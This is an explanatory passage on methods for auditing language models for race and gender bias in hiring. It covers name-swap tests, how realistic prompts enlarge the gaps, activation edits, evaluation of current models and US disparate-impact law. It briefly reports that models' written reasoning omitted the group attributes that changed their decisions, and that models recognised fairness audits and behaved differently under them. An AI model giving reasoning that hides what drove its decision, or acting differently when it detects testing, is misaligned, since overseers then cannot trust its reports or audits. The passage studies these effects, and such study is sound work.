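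Chikahara and colleagues propose limiting the probability that the decision about an individual changes when the attribute changes. They can only calculate an upper bound on this probability from data on people, but an auditor with access to a model can count the decisions that change. Some decisions may change because of the particular name rather than the race it suggests, so the auditor should also count how often the decision changes between two names from the same group.

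### When the prompt becomes more realistic

Most of these audits used short, generic instructions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether the results hold with prompts more like those an employer might use. They took real CVs from the information technology sector, changed the names, and asked each model whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

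With a simple prompt, the difference in interview rates between Black and white candidates was below 2 percentage points in all four open models. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page to the prompt. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points. With the description of Meta, the gap was 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates. The gap remained about as large after the researchers removed all phrases about diversity from Meta's description.

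The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to write out their reasoning before answering, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's group.

These results limit what a swap test can establish, because a name's effect can depend on anything else in the input, including the prompt. An auditor can't tell in advance which changes to the input will matter. Averaging over thousands of CVs gives a precise estimate for the prompt that the auditor used, but the effect under another prompt may be several times larger. In the Texas study, by contrast, GPT-3.5's preferences persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, added anti-discrimination guidance, or moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia.

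Part of the variation may come from turning a score into a yes-or-no decision. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution and that a name adds 0.1 standard deviations. If the model accepts half the candidates, the name raises their acceptance rate from 50% to 54%. If it accepts only 1%, the rate rises from 1.0% to 1.3%. The same effect on scores produces a gap of 4 percentage points in the first case and 0.3 in the second. Karvonen and Marks had to use an older Claude model for the selective prompt because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone, leaving hardly any decisions for a name to change. Auditors should report acceptance rates along with the gaps.

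The same study tested a proxy for race. The researchers took CVs without names and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. The colleges may differ in prestige and other ways, but an experiment on the open models' activations suggests that race was at least partly responsible. The researchers found a direction for race from a separate set of invented scenarios. They set each activation's component along this direction to the midpoint between the two groups' averages, rather than erasing it, and did the same for gender. The edit reduced the gaps between colleges and between names, usually to below 1 point and always to below 2.5.

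### An audit of current models

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, and the callback gap was 0.2 percentage points on a base rate of 56%.

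This does not contradict the results with realistic prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, with which earlier models also had small gaps. Two paraphrases of the instructions made no difference, but a paraphrase changes the prompt much less than adding a page about an employer's culture does.

They also found that models can recognise an audit. When a request listed the same application under four names, the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked afterwards about the request's purpose, the models usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. But they also ranked applications equally every time when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, so the ties are little evidence of how the models treat race.

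To make the purpose less obvious, the researchers had the models rank applications of different quality, and balanced the names so that each race appeared equally often at every level of quality and in every position on the list. A difference in average rank therefore estimates the effect of the name. The models' responses then identified the request as a fairness test, unprompted, only 2% of the time. Across 750 hiring lists, the estimated effect was 0.008 positions (95% confidence interval −0.044 to 0.060). Being first on the list improved an application's rank by 0.11 positions.

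Confounding can easily return, as it did in one of their own tests, which used a reworded prompt. In that part of the data, Black names happened to be on weaker applications, which had an average rating of 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the others. As a result, Black names seemed to receive ratings 0.32 points lower with the reworded prompt. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the effect of the rewording was about −0.01.

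### What the results allow people to conclude

If a well-made swap test shows a gap, the auditor can conclude that the changed signals affect the model's decisions under the tested conditions, without knowing how qualified the real applicants are. If there is no gap, the auditor can rule out an effect of those signals above a certain size under those conditions, but the model may still use proxies for the attribute. The constructivist objection described earlier also applies, since a name is only one part of what race or gender involves.

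A gap in selection rates among real applicants is evidence of unequal outcomes, whatever its cause. American law gives such evidence a limited role, according to *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026). In a disparate impact case under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the plaintiff must first show a disparity. The employer can then defend the disparity by showing that it comes from job-related criteria consistent with business necessity.

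A common rule of thumb for the first step is the four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate below 80% of the majority group's rate counts as initial evidence of adverse impact (*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, 2026). In the postcode example the ratio is 36/54, or 67%, so the employer would have to justify using postcodes. The model that selects 46% of each group would pass, although it penalises every Y applicant.

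Because the rule uses a ratio, it allows a smaller percentage-point gap when few applicants succeed. Rates of 90% and 75% differ by 15 points and pass, while rates of 10% and 7% differ by 3 points and fail. The choice of cut-off can also change the result, as it did for the Texas applicants, so a regulator should ask for the rates at the cut-off the employer uses.

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish ratios of this kind. Gaebler and colleagues wrote in April 2024 that the law did not require employers to do anything further if an audit revealed a disparity. Employers could also decide for themselves whether the law covered them, and only 19 audits appeared in the law's first six months. Legal pressure may be growing. Gao and colleagues report that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday,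 which sells screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. They also note that the European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk.

Selection-rate gaps and name swaps can't show whether a disparity comes from job-related criteria. Yu and colleagues try to find out by estimating how much of a group's effect on a model's score passes through education and experience, and how much through names and addresses. They built 60,800 synthetic CVs from American population statistics, so that these features vary with race and gender roughly as they do among real workers. The two sets of features can interact, so the researchers average over both orders of changing them, as a Shapley value does. In the postcode example, if group affects where people live, all 18 points would pass through the address.

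The division depends on a judgement about which features are legitimate, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that other choices are possible. Someone who thinks that unequal schooling makes a degree requirement unfair would count education as an illegitimate feature. Yu and colleagues also built their dataset on the assumption that first names depend only on gender and age, so race affects only the surname. The dataset therefore can't be used to measure how a model responds to distinctively Black first names, which were central to the original CV experiment.

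A developer can use the two measures to choose a repair. If a name swap changes decisions, removing names before the model reads the CV will stop that effect, though not the effects of colleges or other proxies. If selection rates differ but name swaps have no effect, removing names will not narrow the gap. The developer should then swap suspected proxies, such as postcodes, one at a time, using the employer's prompt and cut-off.
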